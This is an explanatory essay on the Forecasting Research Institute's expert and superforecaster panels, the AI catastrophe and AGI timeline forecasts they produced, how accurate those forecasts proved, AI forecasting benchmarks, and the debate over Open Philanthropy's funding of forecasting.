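Both of these studies took place within a single year. In 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a much larger group every month and is due to run for three years. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 for the panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Superforecasters (58 in that wave) and members of the public (1,022) answer the same questions.

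In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecasts.

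| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. AI has become far more capable since then, so the lower figure probably reflects who was asked. The tournament's organizers looked for specialists in fields relevant to existential risk, while more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or think-tank researchers.

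Forecasters may also associate rapid progress with other dangers, such as weak regulation, that would raise the risk anyway, so the difference between the scenarios is not a pure estimate of what faster progress would cause. But in their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The following wave, in summer 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts under rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

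Some LEAP questions depend on the panel's future opinions, which makes the answers easy to misread. For one, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. FRI's first report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different, because an expert who expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most won't. After readers pointed out the error in November 2025, FRI corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

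FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as commercially available AI that can outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that most panelists will agree by 2050 that AGI exists.

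### How accurate the forecasts have been

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The largest errors were in forecasts about AI, and superforecasters made larger ones than experts did. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

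| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in each field had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

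Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

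Newer forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. One LEAP question was about the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

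*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also reports that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with its model Claude announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The announcement came 14 years before the deadline, though a single event can't show that 60% was too low.

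Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP panelists raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

These errors are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. A forecast of extinction depends on whether powerful AI arrives and whether it would then kill everyone, and benchmark scores are mainly evidence about its arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, as the median superforecaster in LEAP does, and puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, all of it from AGI. If the forecaster became certain that AGI would arrive, that risk would rise by only a quarter, to 0.475%.

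Faster progress could matter more if it leaves less time for safeguards. LEAP's experts rated the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, which is below the tournament experts' 3%. To close the rest of the gap, forecasters would have to change their minds about how dangerous powerful AI is, and the benchmark results don't test how dangerous it is.

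The results weaken the argument that the superforecasters' low estimate deserves more trust because they have better track records. In the tournament, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they did worse on AI questions. The results also don't prove the more worried participants right. FRI found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk, but with only 38 questions and small differences in skill between the groups, a modest link would be hard to detect. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

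### ForecastBench

FRI also tests how well AI systems can forecast. Karger, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues introduced its benchmark, ForecastBench, in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). ForecastBench collects new questions every day from nine sources, which include prediction markets, forecasting platforms, and data such as economic statistics and share prices. The questions are about the future, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for FRI to work on a benchmark of this kind with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's lab.

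The superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of those questions. FRI therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. It links the old questions to the new ones through models that answered overlapping sets. The comparison between superforecasters and new AI systems becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

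The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model in its sample scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the gap between the best systems and the superforecasters was small enough to be due to chance. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Other top systems came from xAI and Google DeepMind. LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

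In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, whose board Tetlock also chairs, disputed the claim of parity, objecting that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with a human score frozen in 2024. FRI acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before answering. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying the price would therefore have earned a high rank, so these scores are poor evidence of independent judgment.

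In a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. These results and those from ForecastBench are good evidence that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions.

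In September 2026 FRI also launched a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models on questions about catastrophe. Their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, against the LEAP experts' 0.3%, 2% and 5%. FRI cites the ForecastBench results as a reason to take the models seriously. But the tournament found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk, and nobody has yet shown one for AI. The models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

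## Whether the forecasts improved decisions about AI risk

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015. How much a funder should spend on such work, on what and how soon depends on when powerful AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and which safeguards would make one less likely. Funders can't answer these questions from past frequencies, because there are no comparable cases to count. Forecasting research offers a way to state guesses as numbers and learn over time whose guesses to trust.

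Suppose a funder can either train new researchers or improve the safeguards on current systems. Training is worth 100 if powerful AI is more than ten years away and nothing otherwise, while the safeguards are worth 60 either way. If p is the chance that powerful AI arrives within ten years, training is worth 100(1 − p) on average, so it is the better choice only while p is below 40%. A forecast that raises the funder's estimate of p from 30% to 50% would therefore change the decision, although an equal increase from 10% to 30% would not.

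### The foundation's reasons

AI was not among Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the 2016 grant. In October 2016, Muehlhauser wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that some of the foundation's work, including its work on AI risk, relied on speculative forecasts about the distant future, but he gave this as a reason to improve its own staff's judgment. In 2019 he wrote that one reason for supporting Tetlock in particular was that Tetlock's studies avoided most of the flaws that made other old forecasts so hard to learn from.

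Open Philanthropy first made the link to catastrophic risk explicit in December 2022, when the stated aims of its first large award to FRI included reducing existential risk. In February 2024 Benjamin Tereick, who led the foundation's work on forecasting, said that informing its own decisions was part of the motive for past grants (Tereick 2024, in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*). He did not say which grants he meant, so his remark is weak evidence that anyone in 2016 or 2017 expected the Penn research to guide spending on AI.

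### How a forecast could change a decision

A forecast can help only if it answers a question that the decision depends on. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, which closed in February 2026, notes, for example, that most people have no reason to act differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. Conditional forecasts, such as the level of emissions if a government adopts a certain carbon tax, are often more useful because they let people compare options. They are also harder to check. If the government never adopts the tax, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and if it does, there is no way to observe what emissions would have been without it.

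Forecasts have to be accurate enough to trust if they are to improve decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the tournament's short-range questions, so a decision-maker can't use their records to decide which group to believe about extinction from AI.

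Finally, a decision-maker has to use the forecast. According to Coefficient Giving, a good track record is often not enough to persuade decision-makers, who also want to understand the reasoning. They may have political or commercial reasons to ignore an unwelcome number. One remedy is for them to agree in advance how a given forecast would change what they do. Even then, a wrong forecast can make the decision worse.

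### The foundation's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy could most easily apply forecasting research to its own grants. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical predictions about those grants in early 2016 so that staff could later check their judgment.

On March 8 of that year, three staff members asked Tetlock how to do this better. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he suggested breaking long-term expectations into clusters of short-term questions. To find out whether AI was advancing fast enough to disrupt labor markets, for example, staff could list events they expected to see along the way, such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. He also suggested hiring an outside forecaster as a benchmark, because if specialists at the foundation couldn't beat a smart generalist in their own field, they had a lot of room to improve.

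For group judgments, he described the Delphi method, in which people submit estimates and reasons anonymously, discuss them, and then estimate again. He said it could improve accuracy by about 10%.

By October, according to Muehlhauser, the foundation had hired developers to build an app that trains people to be well calibrated, which it later released to the public. It also encouraged staff to enter forecasting tournaments and make predictions about grants, though it was not yet putting much effort into ensuring those predictions could be scored.

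Six years later, the foundation published a check of the results, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022). Prieto counted 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project had scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

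A Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, plus calibration error, minus "resolution", which measures how well forecasters separate events that will happen from those that won't. About half of the predicted events happened, so the uncertainty was 0.25. Resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Calibration error was about 0.004, equivalent to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Staff had a realistic sense of how much they didn't know but were not good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto reported that staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes.

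Staff were overconfident when they gave a probability above 90%, since only slightly more than half of those events happened, but they made just eight such predictions. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and the scored predictions were not a random sample. Nearly half had a horizon of two years or less, and many were about whether a grantee would hire staff, whether the foundation would want to renew a grant, or similar questions. Good calibration on such questions is weak evidence of good calibration on AI catastrophe. The check also didn't test whether making predictions led to better grants.

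### What FRI's work has influenced

The best-documented effect of FRI's work is on a funding call for AI benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. In November 2023 the foundation invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out open-ended tasks. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra 2023) announced this call and a second one for research on the real-world effects of language models. The benchmark call led to $25 million in grants.

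Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the persuasion tournament had partly inspired the benchmark call, and that FRI had been told so. The text of the call supports this. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute over how soon AI would have huge effects, citing the tournament twice. Worried and skeptical participants had made the same forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, so those scores could not explain why they disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy also cited FRI's adversarial collaboration, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests might change people's minds. FRI's Ezra Karger commented on a draft of the call.

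The tournament was only one of several influences on the call, which also cited the surprisingly fast progress of models such as GPT-4, other researchers' criticism of benchmarks, and conversations with AI researchers. Open Philanthropy might have issued the call without the tournament. FRI also benefited, receiving $100,000 through the call for an AI forecasting benchmark. The second call closed after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving. One grant funded an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects, probably FRI's LEAP.

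In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted, and linked to FRI's accuracy report. He had come to think that continued fast progress was most likely, and the foundation's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon. But Berger also cited measurements by METR and the research organization Epoch, so FRI's part in this change is unclear. The foundation's giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but Berger attributed the increase to better research opportunities.

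Tereick wrote in 2024 that the tournament had certainly changed the beliefs of some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and that this had influenced careers and spending. He gave no examples.

Rosenberg also said that FRI had done research commissioned for Coefficient Giving's grant decisions, but he didn't name the grants. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards more capable models need, and had advised senior US national security officials. FRI can't disclose most of the details. It shows case studies to its funders, who judge them privately.

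Most of the public evidence shows that influential people have noticed FRI's work. The International AI Safety Report and reports by the think tank RAND cite it, and FRI has presented to bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office. This suggests that policymakers can find the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed anyone's decisions.

### The case against funding forecasting

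Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argued in 2026 that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and said the spending had not demonstrably improved decisions. He contrasted this with causes whose supporters could point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria.

In his view, forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve. He argued that if forecasts were valuable, most of the money would pay teams to answer important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and software. He accepted that a funder might reasonably back an idea with a small chance of a huge benefit, but thought it should stop if the benefit didn't appear. He suspected that funding continued because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels useful and has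 become part of the community's culture.

Much of this criticism is about platforms such as Metaculus, not Tetlock's research. The three Penn grants make up about 2% of Abramovitch's total, or about a fifth if Open Philanthropy's awards to FRI are included. Counting hens is also easier than tracing how information affects a government's decision. But that difficulty doesn't show that the effects exist, and his demand for evidence applies to FRI as well.

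Rosenberg replied that FRI should be compared with think tanks and public data sources such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. Governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations are reliable. For example, he said, economists have a lot of influence over policy on AI and jobs. If their forecasts are on record, governments can later see how far to trust them.

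He also conceded that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped, and he was disappointed by how accurate typical experts and superforecasters had been about AI progress. He thought FRI would be much more useful if it could identify which experts to trust, which it was trying to do through LEAP. He acknowledged that its studies had included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which made it hard to test that view against the view that change will be more gradual. He was unsure whether the research would have enough impact to be worth doing.

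Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. He also wanted FRI to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. For example, if the $25 million for the benchmark call did $5 million more good than the foundation's next-best use of the money, and the tournament raised the chance of the call by 20 percentage points, the tournament would deserve credit for $1 million. Nobody has published an estimate of either number, and the result could be far higher or lower.

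Another reader argued that because Rosenberg's defense relied mostly on AI, FRI should be compared with other ways of making AI safer. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of FRI's funding had gone to projects related to AI. In 2024 the forecaster Eli Lifland, replying to Tereick, had already judged most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants much less valuable than its AI safety grants, though he later said he had probably overstated parts of his criticism. He was more hopeful about forecasts that inform AI companies' risk assessments, work FRI now says it does.

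Rosenberg promised a longer public account of FRI's impact and hoped to release more case studies. The most useful ones would show what a decision-maker planned to do before seeing a forecast and what changed afterwards.

### Whether low estimates could mislead policy

A different critic worried that FRI might have too much influence. Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The critic thought such low estimates were plainly wrong and that FRI's advice could have weakened AI companies' safety policies.

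Rosenberg answered that this advice had mostly covered AI's role in biological and cyber risks, and which safeguards would reduce them. Superforecasters and experts had so far largely agreed on those subjects, so the dispute over extinction is less likely to have affected the advice. Both groups could still be wrong, as they were when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

The danger also depends on how people use the numbers. In a world of 8 billion people, a safeguard that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth would prevent about 3 million expected deaths if the risk is 0.38%, and 24 million if it is 3%, the experts' estimate. A government might reject a costly safeguard on the lower figure and accept it on the higher one, though even the lower figure would justify a lot of spending. But if two safeguards cost the same, the one that cuts the risk by a larger proportion is the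 better choice on either estimate. Forecasts that compare safeguards can therefore be useful even when people disagree about the overall risk.

### The opening and closing of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area in February 2024, with two full-time staff, Tereick and Javier Prieto. Until then, Muehlhauser's AI governance team had handled these grants. The new team wanted to get more decision-makers to use forecasts and to produce forecasts on questions that could affect their choices. Some readers immediately asked whether forecasting was a good use of charitable money. Tereick agreed that forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier, but noted that it had received only about 1% of the foundation's spending.

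The program, later called the Forecasting Fund, lasted about two years. On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It had planned to award $8 million to $10 million through its call for AI forecasting tools, but now expected to support fewer projects than announced. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

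Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. Berger didn't mention it in his letter, published between the two dates, but he wrote that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, so a general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The foundation may have lost confidence in forecasting as a separate cause, or may have preferred to fund it alongside the work it is supposed to inform. Neither reason would be a judgment on Tetlock's research. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected the foundation to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.
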